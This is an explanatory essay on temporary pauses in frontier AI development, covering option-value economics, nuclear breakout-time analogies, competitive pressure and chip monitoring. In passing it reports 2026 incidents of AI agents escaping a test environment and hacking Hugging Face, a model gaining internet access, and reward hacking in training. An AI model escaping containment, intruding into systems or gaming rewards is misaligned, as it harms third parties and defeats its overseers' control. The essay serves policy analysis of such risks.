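# Reversible pauses in frontier AI development: cheap experiments or restraint that collapses under pressure

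## Temporary restraint in AI and the two arguments about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States and a larger, changing group in China. Any of them could pause part of its frontier work and resume it later, and a government could make the companies under its authority do the same. Supporters think that trying such a pause sacrifices little and keeps later choices open, and that companies and governments will accept it more readily than a permanent limit. Critics expect a developer that can easily lift its own restraint to do so as soon as a rival seems to be catching up, leaving it with the losses from the pause and none of the benefits.

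The proposal reached a wide public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signers, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading lab stopped. In October 2025, a more varied group that included Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on "superintelligence", AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until it is reliably safe and controllable, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI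 disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 2 August, 1,324 had signed, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree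 on common limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, as Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

### What a developer can pause

A frontier model goes through several stages, and a developer can halt most of them separately. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. This stage usually takes the most computing power. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the usual problem with RL, reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to the reward that its trainers did not intend, such as cheating on an assessment. Once a model is good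 enough, the developer's staff use it to write code and run experiments, often before any customer sees it. The last stage is public release.

The effect of a pause depends on which stage of development it covers. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, attributes the newest capabilities mostly to more post-training, the phase that includes RL, on older computing clusters. If Hammond is right, a halt to pretraining alone would leave the fastest-moving part of the work running. A halt to release alone would stop even less, because a developer could still use the unreleased model in-house to help build the next one. In research published in June 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,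 OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI did restrict internal use in one case, after the Hugging Face break-in, when it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and limited its own researchers' access to it.

### Pauses, slowdowns, delays and renunciations

A pause is a halt to a defined part of frontier work while other work may continue. For example, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. A pause is reversible if the developer can restart the work quickly and at modest cost. Some pauses end automatically, for example through a sunset clause, which lifts a restriction on a set date unless somebody renews it.

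Other pauses are conditional, beginning or ending when a stated condition is met. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposes a pause triggered when a test finds dangerous capabilities in a model. The scheme has four versions of increasing strictness. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves beforehand to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any one model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

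A slowdown, which people in the industry now mostly call pacing, continues the work at a deliberately reduced speed. Amodei's proposal is an example, and he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The reduced speed may still be very high. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's rate", because he compares it with the acceleration he expects once AI systems do most AI research.

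A delayed release postpones customers' access to a model that has already been built. OpenAI had to put off the full rollout of GPT-5.6 in 2026 after US officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models. The most extreme form of restraint is permanent renunciation, as when the United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969. No frontier AI developer has done anything comparable with its core work. Even the ban on superintelligence proposed in 2025 would last only until the technology is safe, which makes it a conditional pause of unknown length.

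These distinctions explain how Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, can call stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" a few months after his own company paused some training for several weeks. He is rejecting a halt to all AI development. Halting one kind of training for a stated reason is a much smaller measure, and most of the dispute over reversible pauses concerns measures of that size.

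### Acting alone, and the size of the lead

Many people in the industry think the hard part is pausing unilaterally, without waiting for rivals to do the same. The July signers wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Martin compares the position of OpenAI and Anthropic to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both be better off holding back, but both go ahead because each does better that way whatever the other does. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, also quoted by thezvi, disagrees with this comparison. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that stopping is rational even for one lab alone, and that a lab that stops makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz was not ready to go that far, though he wrote that he had become much less sure within two weeks.

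How long a leader can stop alone without falling behind depends on its lead, the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on 37 benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130. From April 2024 the best models gained about 15 points a year, so a five-point gap corresponded to a lead of roughly four months.

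Leads among US developers have been short and unstable. OpenAI was 5.7 months behind that trend at one point in September 2024 and 1.6 months ahead of it in December. Google DeepMind ranged from seven months behind to slightly ahead within May 2024, which is possible because a single release can close a gap immediately. xAI had been almost a year behind at its worst but came within a month of the trend in July 2025. These numbers are too old to show who leads now, but they do show that a leader may get little warning before losing its lead.

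The gap between the United States and China has been longer, and people disagree more about it:

- Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.
- In a separate comparison from May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Most leading Chinese developers release models of this kind.
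- Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the top US and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in performance, as Caixin Global reported in *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026).
- The most recent figure, from late November, points the other way. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a lag of up to nine months, and cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

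Part of the disagreement comes from method. Developers release models weeks or months apart, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier leader exactly. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst has to either compare it with the next frontier model above or below, which understates or overstates the gap, or fit smooth lines through both series. The Stanford figure is a percentage and can't be converted into months. Four to nine months seems a fair reading of the figures for 2026. Each month of lag may also represent a larger difference in capability than it used to. The four-month open-weight gap came to eight points on Epoch's index, compared with five under the older trend.

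Suppose the United States stopped all frontier work for six months, as the 2023 signers wanted, while China continued at its own pace. A seven-month US lead would shrink to one month, and a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit. A two-week stop would hardly matter against China, though it might well matter between two US companies.

This subtraction probably exaggerates the loss. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that some of China's progress comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation. They argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if US companies slowed down, since a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. The AI Futures Project makes the same point in *How to pace the US frontier* and counts the effect on China as a reason for the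 US to start with its own companies.

### The option-value argument

Option value is what it is worth to keep a choice open until one knows more. Supporters of a temporary pause apply the idea roughly as follows:

1. The danger of going ahead is uncertain. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%, and calls his own numbers very approximate. Other experts give figures far lower or far higher.
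2. Going ahead may be irreversible. If AI systems begin to improve their successors faster than people can follow, nobody may be able to take the step back.
3. A pause brings information or protection. Researchers can study the models they already have, and others can prepare their defences.
4. The developer can undo the pause and resume the work.
5. The pause costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.
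6. Because it is temporary, companies and governments will adopt it more easily than a permanent limit.

So a developer or government should be willing to try a pause before it is sure that the danger is real.

The first two premises make waiting attractive in principle, but waiting is useful only if somebody learns or builds something in the meantime, so the argument depends heavily on the third. Amodei's change of mind illustrates this. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he likens studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Three years later, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

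The sixth premise is about politics and has no bearing on whether a pause would do any good, but there is some evidence for it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the July signers, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, attributes the letter's reach to people being able to sign without believing that the time to act had come. Anthropic had likewise argued in June that the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, as Tech Newsday reported in *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). This is evidence that the ability to pause is popular, but many of those who want that ability have not agreed to use it.

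### The collapse argument

A pause collapses when competition leads a developer or government to lift it, or to withdraw a pledge to pause, before the pause has served its purpose. Critics who expect this reason as follows:

1. While one developer or country pauses, its rivals continue.
2. Each alarm about those rivals raises the price of waiting.
3. Nothing holds a reversible pause in place. Whoever declared it can lift it at will.
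4. So it ends before it has done its work.
5. The cost of the pause is then wasted.

The first premise looks strongest between countries. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. An American company that hoped its example would spread would have to persuade many of those Chinese companies. The premise is weaker inside the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the same summer.

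Even an inaccurate alarm can increase the pressure to end a pause. One index puts the Chinese a few percent behind and a news analysis puts them up to nine months behind, so a manager who wants to restart can find a figure to justify it. The commercial pressure is also heavy. In September both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown.

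On the third premise, a pledge made in advance may not be a remedy, since Anthropic has already withdrawn the one it made in 2023. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses of 2026 as a first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. Outside pressure may help. In August Senator Bernie Sanders quoted past promises by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI back to their chief executives and threatened action in the Senate if they did not pause.

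The last step is the most open to doubt, because it assumes a pause is all or nothing. A company that stops RL to repair a faulty training environment may finish in weeks, before any rival has caught up, and it keeps the repair whatever happens next. It couldn't expect to finish that soon if it stopped until it had solved alignment in general, and it might gain little if it restarted halfway.

Supporters and critics both argue from the fact that a developer can easily restart after a pause. Supporters conclude that developers lose little by trying one, while critics conclude that it is unlikely to last. An auditor or a law could make a pause harder to lift, but companies would then probably be slower to agree to it.

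## How quickly paused AI work can restart

A company can lift its own order to pause in an afternoon and still find that its best engineers have left or that a rival has passed it. Calling a pause reversible therefore raises four separate questions:

- Can whoever imposed the pause lift it? A chief executive usually can, at once. A legislature needs a vote, and a government that has signed a treaty may have to give notice first.
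- Do the equipment and the model survive? The equipment is the chips and the data centres around them. The model is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer with a copy can run it or train it further.
- Does the team survive, or do researchers with nothing to train leave for a company that still trains?
- Can the developer regain the position it lost while it stood still?

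Over a few weeks a developer can probably keep its rule, its equipment and its team in its own hands. Its position also depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of AI pauses, works out how long a leader can stand still while a follower keeps going. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month. Diffusion, meaning whatever the follower learns from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it weakens as the gap narrows and there is less left to learn. At constant research speed, the follower draws level after

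*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months. Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, and a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would take only six. The 12 months are an input, which Gan took from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and the 80% follows from them. If Chinese developers owe less than that to American ones, a paused American leader has less time.

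Suppose the leader pauses for 15 months, then lifts the rule with its chips still working and its staff still in place, but the follower overtook it three months earlier. Whether the leader can regain the lead depends on the rival. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability, so a leader that waits three years loses first place but, after restarting, still arrives first at the model's last milestone, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower instead has as much computing power as the leader and starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the former leader has no speed advantage to help it regain the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic look more like this second pair than the pair in Gan's baseline.

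A paused developer recovers some of the lost time if its chip deliveries continue. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling research computing power doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, going from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the last milestone takes 18 months at full speed. A developer that pauses for a year at the start of this stretch needs only 11.2 months afterwards, so it finishes about five months late. A company that cut its chip orders during the pause would lose part of this benefit.

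### What South Africa and Iran would have had to rebuild

Breakout time, a term used by nuclear analysts, is the time needed to go from restraint to the capability that was being held back. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), for nuclear weapons it usually means the time a country would take to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, often put at 25 kg of highly enriched uranium.

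South Africa is the only country to have made nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2020). On 26 February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six finished bombs and a partly built seventh. The government also destroyed programme records, which made it harder for inspectors to work out how much material the country had produced (South African History Online). But it kept the uranium, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated the remaining weapons-grade stock at about 330 kg. An official reply published by the People's Assembly, a parliamentary monitoring site, confirms that South Africa still holds highly enriched uranium and has not downgraded it, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors it around the clock.

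NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each of the old bombs contained 50 to 60 kg, so 330 kg would be enough for five or six. South Africa's breakout time, as usually defined, is therefore zero. But it would still have to rebuild every weapon, and many of the records are gone.

Iran had never built a bomb, and the 2015 agreement left it with a smaller but working enrichment programme. US negotiators had instructions to push breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). A year would give other governments time to respond. The negotiators could adjust the number of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), the size of the stockpile and its level of enrichment, and could loosen one limit if they tightened another. The level counts for a lot, because enriching uranium to 20% takes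 about nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to the 90% used in weapons. The Arms Control Association gives these figures:

| | Centrifuges in use | Enriched uranium in stock | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | more than 10,000, first generation | about 200 kg at 20%, plus a larger stock at 3.67% | 2–3 months |
| Under the 2015 deal | 5,060, first generation | at most 300 kg at 3.67% | about 12 months |
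| June 2020 | more than 6,100, first generation, and several hundred advanced ones | 1,088 kg at 2–4.5% | 3–6 months |

To break out from the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have had to reinstall centrifuges, accumulate low-enriched uranium again and then enrich it to weapons grade. In one example in *Coming Up Short*, collecting the first 1,000 kg takes seven months. If Iran could install better machines quickly, that step would take just over three months, and the whole breakout would take four to five. The deal left room for such improvement. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated from Iran's long-term enrichment plan that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's 13th year.

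The last row of the table shows a reversal in progress. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in May 2019. Within 13 months, at least half of the 12-month buffer was gone. Iran notified the IAEA of each step in advance and said it would return to the limits if the other parties met their obligations. Its restraint was reversible, and it used that to bargain for relief from sanctions.

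Iran would also have to turn the fissile material into a weapon, which former US officials thought would take about another year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 put the time needed at six months for the material and about two years for a bomb.

### What a paused AI developer keeps

A developer that halts one kind of training keeps its chips, weights, code and data, so it can restart within days or weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop in RL training in the summer of 2026, which the company used to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It brought workloads back one by one, and on 18 August many of those involving Astra, a model still in development, were waiting for stricter isolation. OpenAI had its chips and weights throughout, so the new safeguards caused this delay. After a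 research model gained limited internet access in September, the company paused training of its most capable models, and it had resumed by 24 October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Restarting the work is only the first step in a breakout, just as producing fissile material is only the first step in building a bomb. If the developer had nearly finished a training run when it stopped, it may need only days to reach the capability it was holding back. If that capability requires another generation of models, training alone may take months more. A claim that an AI developer could "break out in two weeks" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the capability.

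### Breakout time as the basis for an enforceable pause

In September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, a proposal appeared for an AI pause based on the Iranian pattern. Most plans limit how capable or how large a model may be, but this one starts from the capabilities its author considers gravely dangerous: AI that improves itself without human help, or that enables a biological attack. Supervisors would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to reach either capability from the strongest permitted model, using the permitted number of chips. If the estimate fell below two to three years, they would tighten the limits. The author admits that such estimates will be very rough, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

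Supervisors could lengthen the time needed to restart paused work by capping the chips any one party holds, banning research into more efficient algorithms, or ordering developers to delete their best models. As in the Iran deal, these measures can substitute for one another, so a stricter cap on chips could make up for permitting a stronger model.

The target is demanding by the author's own figures. He puts self-improving AI one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing development would not be enough. He therefore suggests deleting several of the strongest models, including GPT-6. That would add eight months at most, because anyone can still start from the best open-weight models, which he places six to eight months behind. Self-improving AI would then be between a year and a half and a little over two and a half years away, and limits on chips would have to make up the rest of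 the target.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that countries would have to revert to weaker systems, because AI able to automate AI research might make breakout times very short even with little computing power. It also says it appears difficult to verify that the stronger systems had been deleted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers destroying chips, which would lengthen breakout time, but instead relies on tracking them and checking their use so that the world can keep benefiting from them.

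A long breakout time helps only if others notice the breakout before it ends. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as violations need less computing power, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. An Epoch AI search that targeted only large facilities located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

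The Iranian estimates also rested on much better measurements than AI estimates would. Inspectors had published more than a decade of data on Iran's first-generation centrifuges, and the United States reportedly kept some of the same machines to test its assumptions. Nobody has a comparable way to test how fast a secret team would improve an AI model. Supervisors could count chips and list models, but they would have to use judgement to convert that information into months, and governments would argue over the result.

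Even if it worked, a pause that required a developer to delete its best model and give up chips could not be reversed quickly and at modest cost. The developer would keep the right to resume, and perhaps its staff, but would have to rebuild much of what it needs to do the work.

### Three hard cases

**Chips moved to serving customers.** Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI kept working on customer products during its August pause. A developer might go further and use its idle research chips to serve customers. It would keep the chips, but restarting research would mean taking capacity away from paying customers. In Gan's baseline, a developer at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. Adding the research half would roughly double what customers get. But if the developer's computing power doubles in six months, the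 old research programme would fit on half of the new chips. The developer could then restart without taking capacity from customers, unless it had promised them the new chips as well.

An agreement could make this move harder to undo. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that chips on low-bandwidth cables can serve a model but are effectively unable to train one, so the operator would have to rewire the data centre before resuming training. Outsiders might also be able to check what the chips are doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that a chip drew while idle, while training and while running a finished model. A detector that had learned only the two permitted patterns, idling and running a model, flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of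 training, including training disguised in five ways. RL may be harder to catch than pretraining, since much of it is running the model on tasks.

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can continue a suspended run from the latest copy. They may have to abandon a run if, for example, the model has learned to cheat on its tasks and they no longer trust the result. They then return to an earlier copy or start again, and the breakout time includes all the training they have to repeat. A developer that discards four months of training needs about four months to redo it, or less if it has added chips. The research prototype that OpenAI encrypted after the Hugging Face break-in counts as suspended as long as somebody holds the key. The company's largest RL run of 2026 was still being planned when it went on hold in August, so there was no training to lose.

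Algorithmic research that continues during a pause can shorten breakout time. Research was also a weak point in Iran's nuclear deal. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, saw work on advanced centrifuges as perhaps the most important threat to a one-year buffer, though it expected Iran to need at least three years to use them on a large scale. AI researchers can use a new method without building a factory. If a team learns during a pause to train the same model with half the computing, its breakout time falls immediately, without new chips or a larger model that an inspector could detect. A ban on such research would be hard to write, because experiments on how a model learns to misbehave may also show how to train it better. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its August pause for safety reasons, and a company that pauses alone has a strong reason to do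 the same, since what it learns helps it regain its position. Under a treaty, the same research would bring each side closer to a breakout even if both complied with the treaty's wording.

### Cheap to try and easy to abandon

The option-value argument for pausing depends on a quick restart, which limits how much time a developer acting alone loses if the pause was a mistake. If it pauses for two weeks and the danger turns out to be imaginary, it loses those two weeks plus a few days of restarting. If restarting took a year, the same pause would set it back more than a year, and hardly any company would agree to it.

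A quick restart also makes it more tempting to end a pause under pressure. When a rival releases a stronger model, the paused company's managers know they can resume training within days. If restarting took a year, ending the pause would not help them against that release, so they would have less reason to do it. A slow restart carries a different risk, because a developer that needs a year to rebuild, and fears it may have to, will want to start long before the threat is clear.

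In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the ability to restart quickly both protects the agreement and threatens it. Each country complies partly because the other would restart if it caught a cheat. If the leader can respond immediately, both countries gain enough from cooperating to cover the cost of the necessary monitoring until month 18.9. That limit falls to month 14.8 if the response takes one month and to month 10.9 if it takes two. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs behind these dates for illustration, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact months. But a cheat can also restart quickly, and catches up faster as chips accumulate. A follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years into it. Negotiators would want only the compliant side to be able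 to restart quickly, but both sides use the same kind of chips.

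## The option-value argument for a temporary pause

A developer that can restart quickly loses little if its pause turns out to be a mistake. Its potential gain depends on what it learns while it waits. Economists began to put a value on this kind of waiting in the 1970s, for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examine when it makes sense to destroy a natural area whose future value is still unknown. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

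Analysts usually put one average figure on each uncertain benefit and compared the totals. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits he did too. But an owner who leaves land undeveloped can wait until people know more about it and then choose the better use, while an owner who builds can't reverse the decision. Henry showed that using averages leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

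In Fisher's version, with a present and a future period, the option value is

E[max(*build*, *preserve*)] − max(E[*build*], E[*preserve*])

*Build* and *preserve* stand for what each use of the land yields in the future, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what the owner gets by learning before choosing, and the second is what the owner gets by choosing in advance. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the new information and choose as before. The owner still has to weigh this gain against whatever the land would have earned in the meantime.

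Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, showing that a profitable project can still be worth postponing. Take a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year on the price will be either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price goes up is worth 773, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

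The option-value argument requires an irreversible step, information that arrives with time, and freedom to act on that information. Fisher stresses that the last two depend on each other, because postponing a decision has value only if one learns by waiting, and that learning has value only if one is still free to decide. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if waiting cannot reduce the ignorance.

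### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to build a system that is safe with probability 0.8 and dangerous with probability 0.2. In arbitrary units, going ahead gains 40 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, and stopping yields 0. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 on average, which is better than stopping, so a developer with no way to learn more should go ahead.

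Now suppose the developer pauses first, which lowers its expected payoff by *c*. If the system is dangerous, the pause reveals this with probability *d*, and the developer then stops. The pause therefore has a 0.2 × *d* chance of avoiding a loss of 100, which adds 20*d* to the expected payoff. The whole plan is worth 12 + 20*d* − *c*, so the pause is worthwhile only if 20*d* exceeds *c*.

| Chance that the pause reveals a danger (*d*) | Value of pausing first | The pause pays if it costs less than |
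|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 − *c* | 20 |
| 0.5 | 22 − *c* | 10 |
| 0.1 | 14 − *c* | 2 |

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the same rule for companies, which should commit to an irreversible project only when delaying it costs more than the expected information is worth. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of the learning, here 20*d*, from the net value of waiting, here 20*d* − *c*. People often confuse the two. Someone who says that a pause "has option value" may mean only the value of the learning, which is not enough to determine whether to pause.

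The danger is equally large in all three rows, so a grave risk alone does not justify a pause. The pause must also be a good way to find out whether the risk is real.

Some changes to the example matter in practice:

- Tests raise false alarms. If the pause makes a safe system look dangerous with probability *f*, the developer gives up 40 for nothing in 0.8 × *f* of cases, which costs 32*f*. With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, the pause adds 6.8 before costs, not 10. If the developer can look again and restart later, a false alarm costs only a delay.
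- Researchers may also repair the system. Turning a dangerous system into a safe one improves the result from −100 to +40, so a pause that does this with probability *m* adds 28*m*. That is more than it would gain by finding the fault equally often and stopping.
- Longer isn't always better. Suppose each month reveals a tenth of whatever danger is still hidden and costs 1. The first month adds 2, the seventh 1.06 and the eighth only 0.96. The developer should restart after seven months, although a dangerous system would still have a 48% chance of having passed as safe.

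The starting probability matters even more. If the example uses Drake Thomas's 40% chance of disaster, going ahead is worth −16, so the developer should not build the system unless it learns something reassuring. Finding no danger during a pause justifies going ahead only if *d*, the chance that the pause would have revealed a real danger, exceeds 0.4. So if a short pause with weak tests turns up no problem, a developer who was optimistic at the start can restart, but one who was pessimistic should stay paused.

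A larger loss strengthens the pessimist's case. If disaster means a loss of 10,000 and success still means a gain of 40, going ahead is a mistake whenever the probability of disaster exceeds about 0.4%. The option-value argument is therefore aimed mostly at people who would otherwise continue. Someone who thinks extinction is likely and thousands of times worse than success is good already has a reason to stop, and needs the argument only to decide when to start again.

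Economists found something similar when they tried to measure option value for real forests. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but that it mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly.

### When waiting closes options too

In the example, building a dangerous system is the only irreversible step, but in practice a developer that pauses may also lose its lead for good. The OECD chapter points out that climate policy has the same structure, since a government cannot recover what it spends on cutting emissions early or undo the warming that occurs while it waits for better science. Deciding which mistake to risk requires comparing the two, because uncertainty alone doesn't settle the choice.

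Rivals can also make a pause less valuable. The example gives stopping a value of 0 because it assumes that nobody else builds the dangerous system. Suppose instead that a rival would build it anyway with probability *q* and cause the same loss. The developer's discovery then prevents a disaster only if the rival doesn't build the system, so the pause adds 20*d*(1 − *q*). The pause is worth half as much if *q* is one half, and nothing if the rival is certain to go ahead. The developer might lower *q* by publishing its findings if they are convincing, since a rival has little reason to build something that it also believes to be dangerous.

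Some people fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on better chips and rising investment, and that investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably frighten investors and bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out for fear of never being warm again. But she is addressing whether people will want to restart, while wolajacy is worried about whether anyone will pay for it. If AI is as valuable as wolajacy believes, investors would have strong reason to return, so a costly delay seems likelier than a permanent loss. For pauses of a few weeks, the fear looks misplaced, since OpenAI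 stopped and restarted twice in 2026.

A more serious difficulty is that a developer can use up its lead only once. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) argues that if nobody can stop the race, companies that care about alignment should stay ahead and pause together at the last possible moment. They could then do their research with AI systems just short of superintelligence and learn more than they would from today's systems. A company that pauses early uses up its lead when *d* is low.

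Whether that is right depends on how reliably anyone can recognise the last moment. Suppose a pause now has a 30% chance of revealing a danger and a later pause has a 50% chance, but the company may never make the later one. If both pauses cost the same, waiting is better only if the probability of missing the later pause is below 40%. In September 2026, Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thought AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer. At that pace, a company could easily pass the best moment to pause before its managers agreed that it had arrived. Alexander himself calls the plan dangerous, but defends it as the best one available in a world that cannot agree on a global pause.

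### What only building can teach

In the original theory, anyone who waits can learn the value of the land, but waiting teaches people much less about an AI system that nobody has built. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo include two ways of learning in one model. People learn *by waiting* when the technology stays as it is, for instance because researchers study existing systems. They learn *by doing* when they scale the technology up and see what happens. Waiting delays the benefits, while scaling up may expose everyone to irreversible harm.

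In the model, a firm chooses a level of technology in each period and can raise it but never lower it. The technology is either good, so that more of it is better for society, or bad, so that more is worse. The firm takes more risk than is best for society because it captures an outsized share of the gains or doesn't bear all of the harm. The firm's knowledge depends on both the level it has reached and the time that has passed. Some side effects, for example, might appear only after a powerful system has been running for a long time, so neither a long wait at a low level nor a quick rise to a high one would reveal them.

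A regulator watching the firm may know less than the firm does, and doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how much risk it wants to take. The regulator could tax or cap the technology in many ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an *adaptive speed limit* gives society the highest payoff in the worst case. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology in each period if it controlled the firm but had only its own information. It forbids anything beyond that point and doesn't tax anything below it. As the regulator learns more, it moves the cap.

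The guarantee holds because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. If the firm stays below the limit, it probably knows something worrying, and anything bad enough to make it hold back is bad enough for society too. A firm that goes up to the limit does what the regulator would have done anyway. The regulator can therefore leave the firm alone below the limit and still benefit from what only the firm knows.

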